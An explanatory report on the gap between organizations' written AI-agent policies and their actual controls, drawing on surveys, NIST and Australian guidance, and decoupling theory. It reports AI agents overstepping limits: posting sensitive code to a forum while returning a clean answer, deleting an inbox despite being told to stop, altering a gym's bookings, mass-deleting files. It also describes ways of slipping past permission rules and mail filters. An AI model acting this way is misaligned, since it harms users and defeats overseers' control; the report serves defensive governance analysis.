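# Why organizations overestimate the protection their declared AI policies provide

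## From a written AI policy to a prevented action

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as changing files, sending messages or calling other programs, with little human input at each step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act on them in pursuit of complex goals, with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send.

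A declared policy is a written statement of what an organization's AI systems may do and who must approve their actions. A control is anything that helps enforce the policy in practice, such as a permission limit, a review or an alarm. People easily confuse the two because a company can describe its policy to customers, auditors and its board in the same words whether or not it has any controls to enforce it.

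Suppose a home insurance company runs an AI customer support agent that reads incoming tickets, looks up customers' accounts, and emails replies. The company's AI policy says, "No agent may export customer records without approval." A sales manager asks the agent to send records of last quarter's new customers to an outside marketing firm, and the agent starts compiling a spreadsheet. Nobody has approved the export. Whether the spreadsheet leaves the company depends on several things that the written rule does not supply.

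### What has to hold

The company first has to know that the agent exists. The support agent probably went through some kind of review, but an agent that a claims analyst set up over a weekend under the analyst's own login did not, and the policy covers it in writing but not in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends keeping a registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not listed.

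The agent must also have only the access its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. If the support agent could not read customer records, or could not send anything outside the company, it could not carry out the export. But its job requires looking up accounts and emailing people, and that access is enough for an export. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, that access control can remove a whole category of action but usually ignores what the agent did beforehand, so it cannot distinguish an ordinary reply from an email that follows a bulk read of the database. The company can still narrow the agent's access, for instance to one account at a time, but how far to narrow it is an open problem. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when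 nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take.

"Access" also covers both what an agent can do and what it can reach, which the research firm Gartner treats separately. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) sorts agents into four levels: those that only read and show results to the person asking, those that draft actions for a human to carry out, those that need approval for every action, and those that act alone within set limits. The insurance company's sentence doesn't distinguish between these levels, even though a read-only agent can hardly export anything by itself and an agent at the top level can do so with nobody watching.

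If an agent with enough access attempts the export, the company can block it only if the attempt reaches an enforcement point, where software checks an attempted action and allows, holds or blocks it. An enforcement point in front of the company's email system would not stop an upload to a file-sharing site, or a script that the agent writes to contact the mail server directly. Any agent that can run code could use such a script, and Kaptein and colleagues list this route among the unsolved problems. Enforcement can also fail when a system checks permissions too early. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up and reuse the answer, so an attacker who later takes over a component can exploit the outdated "allow".

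The check then has to detect the prohibited act, which can take many forms. Whoever wrote the policy probably pictured a file going to an outsider, but software needs a specific pattern to match. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a remote server. The rule does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. Customer records can be sent in far more ways, such as in an attachment, as forty rows pasted into the body of a message, or in a summary that happens to include names and addresses.

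A language model can help recognize the consequences of software tools, up to a point. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools by consequences such as deleting, sending or spending, using only each tool's name, description and input format. On 100 tools reserved for testing, the model agreed with human labelers about the main action 90% of the time and about the full set of actions 69% of the time. Yan chose many of the tools for their ambiguity, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary collection.

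Once the check recognizes the export, it must be able to refuse it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish evaluation before an action, which can prevent it, from evaluation afterwards, which can only record and flag it. Some companies can only evaluate afterwards, because the outside service that supplies their agent may provide logs but no way to intercept actions. Runtime enforcement, in the strict sense, means a technical check that can refuse an action when it is attempted, so reviewing logs later does not qualify.

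Finally, someone has to learn when any of this fails. That will not bring the spreadsheet back, but it affects whether another one is sent. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a failure stays hidden. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, and an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. In the audit log, these actions look like a trusted agent's routine work. At the insurance company, the log would similarly show that the support agent sent an email, which it does all day.

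If an agent needs both customer data and an external channel, a gap at any of these points except the last can let the export through, no matter how well the company handles the others.

### What each measure can and cannot do

A manager at the insurance company, asked what prevents an unapproved export, might name any of seven measures. They do quite different jobs.

| Measure | At the insurance company | What it can do | What it cannot do |
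|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The sentence about exports | Settle what counts as a violation and who answers for it | Act on any software |
| Instruction to the model | The same sentence in the agent's standing prompt | Make an export less likely | Stop an export that the agent attempts |
| Permission | The agent's account may open customer files and send email | Rule out every action it does not cover | Tell a proper use of the access from an improper one |
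| Log | A record of every email the agent sent | Let someone reconstruct events | Draw anyone's attention |
| Alert | A message to the security team about a large attachment | Bring a person to the problem | Hold the email until that person arrives |
| Human approval | A manager clicks yes or no before the email leaves | Bring judgment and context to a single case | Make up for a reviewer who is not paying attention |
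| Block | The mail system refuses the attachment | Prevent the export | Catch an export that it does not recognize or that takes another route |

Instructions are easy to overrate because they resemble the policy most closely and can even use the same wording. Anthropic says that in its own product, the surrounding program enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model attempts. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

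In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents go beyond what their users authorized. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and ran four models in a test environment that deliberately left the unauthorized action possible. Agents took such an action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a compilation error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent posted sensitive code to the forum through the user's account, then reported the correct fix, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the answer.

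Because these tasks are based on known failures, 19.2% does not estimate what happens on an ordinary working day. An explicit ban in the prompt might also lower the figure. But it would still be a rate, and the insurance company's "no agent" policy is a claim about every attempt.

The insurance company's policy depends on human approval. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. These were members of the public in a simulation, and a trained reviewer with fewer requests to handle may do much better. But if the insurance company counted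 every approved export as compliant, by that standard all 133 of these actions would be compliant too.

### Why agents strain older rules

The export rule may well be older than the agent. Companies have long had similar rules in their employee handbooks and IT security policies, but other factors also discourage employees from breaking them. An employee who compiles a customer list for an outside firm has some idea what the rule is for, needs an hour or so to break it, and leaves their name on the email. Conventional software follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance, so a reviewer can inspect it before anyone runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents.

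One difficulty is that agents choose their own steps. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent may take a different route each time it does the same task, and they have seen routes ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A reviewer therefore has no single procedure to approve. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. Most people who wanted a place in a gym class would not have thought to write a rule against tampering with other people's bookings.

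The faster an AI agent acts, the less time anyone has to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly deleted more than 450 files a second. Even at a tenth of that rate, about 14,000 files would be gone by the time a person opened an alert five minutes after the deletions began.

Agents also tend to work with borrowed access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on agent identity, describes people giving agents their own passwords, and agents running on a worker's computer under that worker's account. Such an agent can reach whatever the person can reach, and the records attribute its actions to the person. If the claims analyst's weekend project exports customer records, the database registers the analyst as the user. The analyst may be authorized to use the database, and it can't apply a rule about agents because nothing identifies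 the user as one. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Standards that would help already exist, but practical guidance on applying them to agents is at an early stage. In November 2026, the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") at NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, still listed the project's status as soliciting comments.

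### Protection and belief in protection

The insurance company's actual protection is how reliably its controls would stop the unapproved exports that agents would otherwise carry out. The protection it believes it has depends on what its people think and on the documents they rely on. Overestimation is the believed protection minus the actual protection. If the managers expect their controls to stop nine unapproved exports in ten, but the controls would stop only four, the company overestimates its protection by five in ten.

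A company with respectable controls can still badly overestimate its protection, and may connect its agents to more systems as a result. A company with hardly any controls is exposed, but if it knows this, it may not overestimate its protection at all, and it has good reason to keep its agents away from the customer database. A company's belief in its protection can also change by a different amount than the protection itself. Pasting the export rule into the agent's prompt probably raises protection a little, but if the next report to the board lists it as a technical safeguard, belief may rise much more. People within a company can also hold different beliefs. The engineer who configured the mail filter may know exactly which routes it misses, while the directors who decide what the agents are allowed to do have only seen the summary.

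TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Exabeam, calls the state of agent governance a self-assessment problem. It describes companies that adopt a framework and mark the risk as "mitigated" in their register while the agent keeps its broad permissions and nobody monitors its behavior. Exabeam has an interest in that diagnosis, and the piece does not measure how common the pattern is. To measure it, someone would have to ask managers how well protected they think their companies are, then test the protection in those same companies, for example by trying to export dummy customer records. Most of the available figures come from asking managers, so they are evidence of what managers believe about their protection.

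## What surveys show about confidence and actual controls

At least one survey asked the same people about both their confidence and their controls. In August 2026 the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) published *Agents Without Guardrails*, a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned it. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed (48.5% very confident and 45.5% somewhat confident). But only 32.7% said that their organizations give agents least-privilege access for their task.

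### Confidence about access

Most of the other organizations (38.1% of the whole sample) gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Nearly 11% of the sample gave an agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it, almost 9% had no consistent process, and 7.9% gave broad access that they rarely or never reviewed. Cequence Security's press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, describes all of the remaining two-thirds as running on broad standing permissions, but in SecureWorld's breakdown only 46% of the sample did.

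If all 202 people in EMA's survey answered both questions, at least 124 of them, or 61%, were confident but did not report least privilege. About 190 were confident and about 136 did not report least privilege. Those two groups add up to 326, which is 124 more than the number of people surveyed, so at least that many must have been in both. The percentages alone don't show the exact overlap.

Not all of those 124 people were overestimating their protection. "Somewhat confident" is a modest claim, and a company that reviews its agents' broad access may have good reason to think that access isn't excessive. According to TechInformed, the least-privilege question was about new agents, so some companies may have narrowed the access of older ones. The sample also includes organizations that were only evaluating agents, and some of their answers may describe plans.

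If we count only the very confident, the minimum overlap falls to 32 people, or 16% of the sample, although the true number could be as high as 98. A different strict count includes both levels of confidence but only the practices that are hardest to defend: inherited permissions, access that is rarely or never reviewed, and no consistent process. By that count, at least a fifth of the sample had some confidence that agents had no excess access, even though their way of granting access gave them little basis for that confidence. This is probably the firmest evidence of overestimation in the surveys discussed here.

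The same survey found that only 34.2% of organizations evaluate an agent's authorization when it attempts an action. This figure and the 94% measure different things, though reports of the survey often set them side by side. A company could keep its agents' access narrow through standing permissions and never check individual actions. It would then be right to deny that its agents had excess access, even though it had no runtime enforcement. The 34.2% also doesn't indicate how many of an organization's agents the check covers.

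In EMA's survey, 54.5% of organizations required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the requirement. Another 32.2% had the requirement but did not enforce it consistently. Practice in this second group clearly falls short of policy, but a manager who reports the shortfall is not overestimating that control. A survey can therefore show that many policies are weak without showing that anyone is mistaken about them.

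SecureWorld also reports that 92% were confident that their governance frameworks could keep pace with agentic AI, while 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. EMA's report treats the delays as a sign that governance is applied too late, but they could equally be a sign that governance works, since reviews are partly meant to stop bad deployments.

### Confidence about visibility

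Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47% of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable agent inventory. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 41% of the sample lacked such an inventory but were confident that their agents had no excess access. They may have been right, but a company can hardly judge the access of agents it doesn't know about.

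*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), published by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, is based on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the survey, 68% of organizations said they had high visibility into their agents and autonomous workflows, yet 82% reported having unknown agents in their environments. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the sample reported both high visibility and unknown agents. The Alliance discloses that Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, financed the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

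Part of this apparent contradiction may come from the order of events. A company that searches its systems thoroughly will find agents it didn't know about, add them to its inventory, and then truthfully report high visibility, while a company that never looks will find none. To separate these cases, the Alliance would need to know when and how each company found its unknown agents, and whether it kept finding more. A company with "high" visibility may also still be missing a few agents, and even one with access to customer records could matter a great deal.

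The Alliance's article cites incidents as further evidence that the reported visibility is illusory. In the past year, 65% of organizations had an agent security incident, and all of those organizations reported business impact. But an organization can see an agent without being able to stop it, and one that reports an incident has at least noticed it. Reported incidents are therefore poor evidence that organizations can't see their agents.

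Other surveys found much less confidence. For *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), Okta, which sells identity management software, surveyed 306 executives who lead security policy or oversee incident response. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the AI agents in their environment, and 46% that they could centrally control what those agents can access. Most (81%) were concerned about excessive AI access.

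Okta's respondents may have known more about their agents than EMA's, who included chief information officers and IT directors. The questions also differed. Okta asked about identifying *all* agents, which an organization can't do if it has forgotten even one, while EMA's 94% includes respondents who were "somewhat" confident.

How a pollster groups the answers can matter as much as how it words the question. In another survey, for the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance asked whether organizations' identity and access systems could manage agents effectively. Of the respondents, 18% were highly confident, 35% moderately confident and 29% slightly confident. A journalist could accurately report that only 18% were highly confident, that 53% were at least moderately confident, or that 82% had some confidence.

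People may also judge agents in general more harshly than their own. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey on agent identity, nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary. That is hard to reconcile with EMA's 94% unless the two samples were very different or many people think the problem is at other companies.

Business managers seem ready to admit that their controls fall short. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, all at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In each of five categories of AI, more than half said that their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. 87% said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor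 and control AI. The figure was 90% at companies with revenue up to $5 billion and 70% at larger ones. These answers do not suggest that managers think the problem is solved, though a manager could want better controls and still consider the present ones adequate.

### How few can trace or stop an agent

Estimates of how many organizations can reconstruct an agent's actions vary widely. EMA found that about 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, so roughly 54% could. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organizations can audit every agent action, while 70% let agents act without human sign-off. In a survey by the vendor Salt Security, only 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did, according to *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (Radar Digital, 2026). "Fully track" is a stricter standard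 than "easily produce", so some of the difference probably comes from wording.

Results on stopping an agent are lower and vary less between surveys. In Salt's survey, 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically. In EMA's, 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Automated containment does not necessarily prevent harm, because the home insurance company's spreadsheet could be gone in well under a minute. The 17.5% and 32.2% figures suggest that only a minority of organizations can stop an agent without waiting for a person, though neither directly measures runtime enforcement.

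These results also depend on what respondents count as a control. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals on how their organizations secure AI. The organizations most often used general-purpose security tools they already had, and least often used products made specifically for AI. The insurance company's old mail filter might block an agent's export even though its security chief reports having no AI-specific enforcement. The security chief might also count that filter as protection for AI even though the agent can upload the file to a website instead.

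Some organizations doubt the controls they have. In a survey reported by CIO Influence, 63% had AI security coverage in place, but 52% were not fully confident that their controls would detect compromised AI. Such doubt limits how much organizations can overestimate their protection, however poor the controls turn out to be.

### Where the Gravitee figures come from

Some of the most widely repeated figures on this subject appear together. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reproduces a VentureBeat passage that introduces a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs. The passage then lists three findings: 82% of executives say their policies protect them from unauthorized agent actions, 88% of respondents reported agent security incidents in the past year,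 and only 21% have runtime visibility into what their agents do. The three findings probably do not describe the same people, although the passage reads as if they do.

Gravitee (2026) reported on a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents. Gravitee's later release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), says the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain in December 2025, at banks and enterprises with at least 250 employees. VentureBeat's passage gives a sample of 919, which may come from a separate survey.

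Neither of those two releases contains the 82% figure. VentureBeat attributes it to Gravitee, but the passage does not give the question's wording. The wording matters because an executive who agrees that policies provide protection may mean that the company has technical blocks, or only that employees know the rules. The figure is also easy to confuse with the Cloud Security Alliance's 82%, which is the share of organizations with unknown agents.

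Gravitee's announcement does include the 88% figure, but with a qualification that VentureBeat left out. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), respondents said whether their organization had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident. Gravitee also dropped the qualification in April 2026, when its headline for the launch of a product for controlling agents stated that 88% of firms "report security incidents".

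Sources disagree about how many AI agents companies monitor. Gravitee announced that 47% were *not* actively monitored or secured, and repeated this figure in March and April. CSO Online reported that a mean of 53% were not monitored. Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, agrees with CSO Online, writing that organizations monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents.

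The 47% figure is more likely the share of agents that are monitored. Two news reports give matching figures, and whoever wrote the press release could easily have reversed the number. Gravitee's breakdown by industry doesn't settle the question. It puts the unmonitored share between 42% and 50% in all five industries, which is consistent with the company's version, but anyone who reversed the overall figure probably reversed these too. The healthcare figures hint at a reversal. As published, healthcare has the smallest share of unmonitored agents and the highest incident rate, at more than 90%. With the labels reversed, it would have the largest unmonitored share, which fits the incident rate better. This is weak evidence, because companies that monitor more may also notice more incidents.

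Either way, respondents thought that about half of their agents went unmonitored, but they could only estimate the share among agents they knew about. Gravitee's total of three million agents is even less certain because, according to CSO Online, it extrapolates the mean of 36.9 agents per surveyed business to an estimated 85,250 large businesses in the two countries.

The 21% figure most likely comes from Akto, which sells security software for agents. It is absent from the two Gravitee releases but matches a result in Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), a survey of just over 100 security leaders and architects. On its page, Akto defines the 21% as the share of organizations with a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of agents and their connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents to outside tools. In its press release, however,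 Akto (2025) described the 21% as the share with full visibility into agents' actions, tool use, or data access. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) repeated a similar version.

Akto also reports that 79% of organizations lack a governance policy for agent permissions and monitoring. Since 79% and 21% add up to 100%, Akto may have labeled the same question in three ways, although a list of agents, a view of what they do and a policy on their permissions are very different things. The sample was also only about 100, which would leave a margin of error of about eight points either way even if it were random. The three findings that VentureBeat listed together therefore cannot show that executives who trust their policies lack runtime visibility. The confidence and visibility figures probably come from different people who answered different vendors' questions.

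### What an incident proves

An organization can judge its controls accurately and still have an incident, although many reports treat incidents as proof that confidence was misplaced. Suppose the insurance company's managers correctly believe that their controls stop nine in ten unapproved exports. If agents attempt 20 such exports in a year, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

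Security leaders can be reasonably confident and still expect incidents. The VentureBeat passage also mentions an Arkose Labs survey in which 97% of enterprise security leaders expected a material incident caused by an AI agent within 12 months. An incident would disprove a belief that controls stop every attempt, but respondents to these surveys are rarely asked whether they believe that. A company that had an incident last winter may also have fixed the problem before it told a pollster in summer that it was confident.

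The surveys also count very different events as incidents. In another survey, this one for the vendor Zenity, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% of respondents had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past year and that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. FusionAuth, an identity software company, asked 312 technology and security leaders about AI incidents related to identity. *The More Confident in AI Security, the More Likely Breached, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 65% had a confirmed incident and a further 23% had a near miss.

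| Sponsor | Event | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence | An agent acted out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| Zenity | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Salt Security | Unauthorized operations, reported or suspected | 49.8% |
| Cequence | An agent acted out of scope, near misses included | 65% |
| Token Security | Agent security incident | 65% |
| FusionAuth | AI identity incident, confirmed | 65% |
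| FusionAuth | AI identity incident, near misses included | 88% |
| Gravitee | Agent security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |

The share more than doubles in EMA's survey for Cequence when the count includes near misses. Near misses are especially ambiguous as evidence of protection, because a control may have caught the action as its owners expected, or an employee may just have happened to notice it before it did damage.

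Two surveys split their incident figures by confidence, with opposite results. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 750 enterprise leaders surveyed for AvePoint, a data management company. According to AvePoint (2026), 82.7% were very or extremely confident in their ability to prevent unauthorized data access. Among the very confident, 72% had experienced an AI-related unauthorized access incident in the past 12 months, compared with 62% of the extremely confident. In FusionAuth's survey, 84% of the extremely confident had a confirmed incident, compared with 64% of the next most confident group.

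FusionAuth's result produced headlines linking confidence with breaches, while AvePoint's fits the usual expectation that the most confident organizations are somewhat safer. Neither result establishes a cause. Using many agents may make an organization both more confident and more prone to incidents, and organizations that improve their controls after an incident may become more confident. Better monitoring can also raise both confidence and the number of incidents a company finds.

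AvePoint's figures still deserve some weight because they concern the same people and nearly the same subject. Most respondents in both confident groups had suffered the kind of event they were confident of preventing. This is strong evidence of overestimation if a respondent meant that such access would not happen, but much weaker evidence if they meant that the company would stop most attempts.

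### The sponsors and the missing table

Vendors that sell a remedy paid for most of these surveys. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), an article by Cequence's vice president of marketing, moves from EMA's findings to the company's product, which evaluates agents' actions at runtime. This commercial interest does not make the data false. Findings of low confidence can help sell security software as well as findings of misplaced confidence can, so the sponsors' interest does not predict which answer a survey will produce.

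The vendors' summaries make the gap between confidence and controls look wider or more alarming than the underlying answers do. The 94% in Cequence's headline combines "very" and "somewhat" confident, Gravitee dropped "suspected" from its headline, and Akto described an inventory as visibility. The samples are another limitation, because the published descriptions of EMA's and Gravitee's methods do not mention random selection. If EMA's sample had been random, chance could have moved the 32.7% by six or seven points, far too little to close the gap with 94%, but that margin does not account for bias in who was recruited.

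EMA already has the answers it needs to publish a table of confidence against provisioning, which would be much more informative than the separate totals. About 66 respondents reported least privilege, and 98 were very confident. If all 66 were among those 98, two-thirds of the very confident had good grounds for their confidence, and confidence was a useful sign of better practice. If confidence and least privilege were unrelated, only about a third of the very confident had such grounds, the same share as among other respondents. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities. Similar tables could show how many people with "high visibility" keep finding unknown agents, or how many executives who trust their policies have a control that can block an action.

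Such a table would measure overestimation only if both questions covered the same agents at the same time and the confidence question were specific, such as "Of every ten unapproved exports that agents attempt, how many would your controls stop?" Even then, it would compare one person's answers with each other. At the insurance company, an IT director who has never heard of the claims analyst's weekend project would leave it out of both answers. Asking employees as well, as Okta did for *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), gives a second view.

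## Why organizations adopt policies that daily work does not follow

In EMA's survey, nearly a third of organizations required every AI agent to have its own identity but did not enforce the requirement consistently. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that an organization can benefit from a rule that nobody enforces, because much of the benefit comes from outsiders who never see its daily work.

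### What a policy earns without enforcement

Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed in *Institutionalized Organizations* that modern organizations adopt much of their formal structure, meaning their official departments, programs, goals and policies, to gain legitimacy. When an organization has the structures its society considers rational, investors, courts and regulators accept it as competent and responsible. This legitimacy brings money and protection from blame, whether or not the structures improve the work. The usual explanation had been that formal structure coordinates work, but researchers who studied organizations closely kept finding that people broke the rules and failed to carry out decisions.

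One of their examples is no-smoking signs, which an organization needs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". Another is an economic analysis of a plan, which reassures investors even if nobody in the company reads or believes it. If the plan later fails, managers can use the analysis to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

The home insurance company can use its export rule without a mail filter to enforce it. When a bank that sells its insurance asks whether the company has rules for AI, it can answer yes. If the spreadsheet of new customers leaks, the company can show a regulator that it had forbidden such exports.

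Meyer and Rowan give two reasons why organizations leave their own rules unenforced: general rules often fit particular cases badly, and different outside groups make incompatible demands. Close inspection would expose both problems, so organizations inspect lightly and let people sort out the details informally. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal rules from daily work "decoupling". Suppose an insurance company's policy requires approval for any export of customer data, and its claims staff send customers' names and addresses to roofers and plumbers every day. Read literally, the policy requires approval for each message. Enforcing it literally would delay repairs, while adding a long list of exceptions would make the policy less reassuring to outsiders. The company can avoid both problems by leaving the wording alone and not checking whether staff follow it.

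Meyer and Rowan also describe a "logic of confidence", which may help explain why organizations overestimate their protection. People in a decoupled organization assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they tactfully overlook signs that they aren't. Boards, accrediting agencies and other outsiders do much the same. Inspecting the work threatens this good faith because it implies that something may be wrong. If this is right, the organizations that depend most on the appearance of a policy are the least likely to collect evidence that could correct their belief in it.

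Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to decouple policy from daily work mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less where buyers can inspect a product. The results of an AI policy are also hard to judge. A year without a known export could mean that the controls worked, that no agent attempted an export, or that nobody noticed one. However, their paper is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test, and applying it to AI agents is an inference.

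### Policies that people follow without result

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research that followed. They use the term policy–practice decoupling for the gap that Meyer and Rowan described, in which a policy exists but daily work does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy but it does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that this second form has become the more common and more consequential one, as growing demands for accountability push organizations to follow their own policies.

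If the insurance company's support agent emails the spreadsheet and nobody asked for approval, the company has not followed its policy. If a manager approves the export without looking at it, everyone has followed the policy, but the customer records have still gone to the marketing firm. An auditor who only checks whether exports have approvals would catch the first failure but not the second. A company that gets its managers to approve every export may therefore become more confident in its protection than those approvals justify.

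According to Bromley and Powell, when organizations try to monitor activities whose connection to their goals is unclear, their internal structures become more complex, reform never ends, and resources often move away from core goals. The insurance company might set up an AI committee, then a quarterly review of the committee's approval statistics, and staff both with engineers who could have been closing the file-sharing route around the mail filter. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), an article about corporate social responsibility, calls for research on how companies' activities affect the environment and society, not only on whether companies carry them out.

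### Faking it and muddling through

When an organization doesn't follow its own policy, the cause is often something other than dishonesty. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied social responsibility policies at 17 multinational companies in seven industries. They conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives. They put similar companies in groups of two or three, each with at least one company that carried out its policies consistently and one that did not.

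On paper, the 17 companies were almost identical. All of them published ethical codes, mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, and reported at least partly under the same international guidelines. Sixteen had joined the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of responsible conduct, and the one that had not was among the best at implementing its policies. A survey of these companies' policies alone would have revealed almost nothing about what they did.

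The researchers then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome. They found two combinations that occurred with decoupling, each at three companies.

Three companies were "faking it". Outsiders could not easily see their practices, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and were less interested in the business opportunities it might bring. All three placed their social responsibility units in communications or corporate relations. An executive at one of them acknowledged the company had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its behavior.

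Three other companies were "muddling through". Outsiders disagreed about what these companies owed society, and so did the companies' own managers. Business units and regions developed their own versions of the policy, which sometimes conflicted with the official one. Headquarters did not plan this, and it happened even where outsiders could see it fairly easily. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought even its headquarters staff did not know enough about conditions there.

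Executives who fake a policy may mislead customers, regulators or their own board, but they need not overestimate the company's protection themselves, because they know that daily work does not follow the policy. Executives who muddle through can sincerely believe that it does. At the insurance company, the sales department might interpret the export rule as "check with your manager", while the IT department treats it as a setting on the support agent. Both could truthfully report that they had implemented the policy, and head office might never learn that they had interpreted it differently.

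Companies that carried out their policies consistently also followed two patterns. In some, managers saw business opportunities in doing so, and in others, managers agreed about the company's responsibilities even though outsiders did not. But managers at one extractive company agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities and spent little on carrying out the policy. By the method's own measure, the study's two combinations for decoupling covered only 58% of it, and interviews from a single period cannot show what caused what.

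Even when managers agree on a rule, the company still has to turn it into habits. *Information systems security policy implementation in practice* (Niemimaa and Niemimaa, 2017) is an ethnographic study of an IT service provider that was introducing information classification, the standard security practice of labeling information by how sensitive it is. The rule clashed with existing ways of working, and the security managers understood too little about employees' work and took too little part in it. Implementation went better when they let working practices shape the policy and involved employees in changing their own routines. The study covers only one company, but none of the obstacles it describes involves bad faith. The insurance company's security team might similarly write its export rule without knowing about the roofers.

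### When stricter enforcement widens the gap

Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that stricter enforcement, the obvious remedy, can backfire when it is hard to see what people are doing, trace the effects of their actions and measure the results. The paper's main example is voluntary sustainability standards for products such as coffee, timber and fish.

When outsiders cannot easily observe companies' behavior, a company can claim to follow a standard without doing so. The people who run the standard respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and lists of best practices, and more companies then comply. But the problems the standard is meant to solve have complex causes that vary from place to place, so uniform rules fit many places badly. Companies that must follow them to the letter also have less freedom to do what would work locally.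 Narrowing the gap between policy and practice can therefore widen the gap between means and ends, and vice versa.

Suppose the insurance company tries to make its export rule enforceable. It defines an export as an attachment with more than 50 customer records and grades departments on the percentage of their exports that had approval. Every department soon scores 100%. An agent that pastes 40 records into each of five emails has not exported anything under this definition, and an employee who notices has less reason to report it than under the old, vaguer rule.

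Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the studies of sustainability standards that Wijen cites report effects ranging from positive to negative. The trade-off is likely to be weaker for some AI controls than for others. If the claims analyst's agent has no access to the customer database, it cannot export customer records in any format. That limit can be strict and still serve its purpose because it is easy to define and check. Strictness is more likely to backfire when a rule depends on judgment, such as a requirement that managers consider each request carefully.

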